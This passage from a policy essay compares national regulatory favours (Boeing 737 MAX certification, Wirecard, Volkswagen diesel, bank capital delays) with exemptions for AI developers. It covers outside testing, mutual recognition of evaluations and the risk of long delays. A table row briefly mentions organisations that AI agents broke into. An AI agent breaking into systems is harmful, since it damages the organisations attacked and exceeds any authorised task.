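| 737 MAX | None for delegation | Not all of it | Hardly | Passengers and crew | Only after the second crash |
| AI exemptions | Some; none for American open models | Often only what developers choose to share | Yes for open models after release; partly for closed ones | Organisations that AI agents broke into | Sometimes, as with EU inquiries and British tests |

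An end date limited the banking delay more effectively in Britain than in the EU. Britain kept its final deadline and shortened the phase-in. The EU stayed within a strict two-year limit, but then used another power to give banks three more years of relief. A legislature that wants an AI exemption to end would therefore have to limit the total relief, not just the number of postponements.

Information alone was not enough in the Wirecard and diesel cases. BaFin had access to the Financial Times's reporting on Wirecard, and the Commission had its own researchers' results on diesel emissions. Mehta writes that in both banking and AI, discovering a risk does not mean that anyone acts on it. An authority that receives a worrying AI test result needs someone with the power and independence to respond, especially when the result could embarrass a company the government supports.

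Boeing's case was different because important information never reached the right officials. An exempt AI developer could likewise improve a model's hacking skills late in training without telling anybody. Even a developer that reports could repeat Boeing's mistake if it described the model as it was before that improvement.

The diesel case is the best argument for outside testing, because researchers needed only ordinary cars and portable equipment, not Volkswagen's permission. Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar lesson from consumer products and energy, arguing that policymakers should use the industry's expertise but have independent ways to check its claims. Outsiders can test an open-weight AI model in much the same way, but the developer of a closed model can block their accounts.

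American regulators caught Volkswagen because they had their own rule and checked the cars themselves, but European aviation officials had largely relied on the FAA's certification of the MAX before the crashes. Plans for AI authorities to recognise one another's procedures carry the risk of similar reliance. If officials in Brussels and London both accept an American evaluation, they save developers two tests but may repeat any mistake the Americans made. They could avoid this by sharing results while each keeping the right to retest a model.

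A government has less reason to prevent harm abroad, whether from AI models or older products. Most of the estimated deaths from Volkswagen's cars in Germany were in other countries, and only the few Americans on the two crashed planes could have voted for the Congress that encouraged delegation.

### Where the comparison fails

These four cases are weak evidence of how often favours for national firms end badly, because all four are well known, three of them because they ended in disaster. If regulators had favoured a thousand national companies and only three of those favours had ended in disaster, the same three would still be in the textbooks. To estimate the risk, researchers would need a list of such favours that someone compiled before knowing the outcomes.

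Wirecard and Volkswagen also committed fraud, whereas an AI developer that stays below an exemption threshold breaks no law and may publish everything about its model. The two scandals are therefore better evidence about a regulator that ignores violations than about a legislature that openly exempts small models. Boeing's case is closest to AI rules that let a developer design and run its own tests.

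AI tests are also less settled than the older ones. Chemists can measure nitrogen oxides accurately, but evaluators disagree about how to measure what a model can do. This makes a short delay to improve the tests more reasonable for AI than it was for cars.

A long delay, however, is more dangerous in AI than in banking. Mehta proposes adjusting AI safeguards over weeks to a few quarters, rather than over the multi-year cycles used in banking. At the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index, AI models would gain about 28 points during a two-year delay like the EU's, well above the 19-point gap between Mistral's and OpenAI's models in April 2026. A bank's trading desk changes much less in two years, so supervisors who wait usually face a similar problem afterwards.

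Authorities can also correct a mistake more easily with cars and aircraft than with open-weight AI models. Volkswagen could recall cars to replace their software, and governments grounded almost the entire Boeing 737 MAX fleet within days, but nobody can recall or disable every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.
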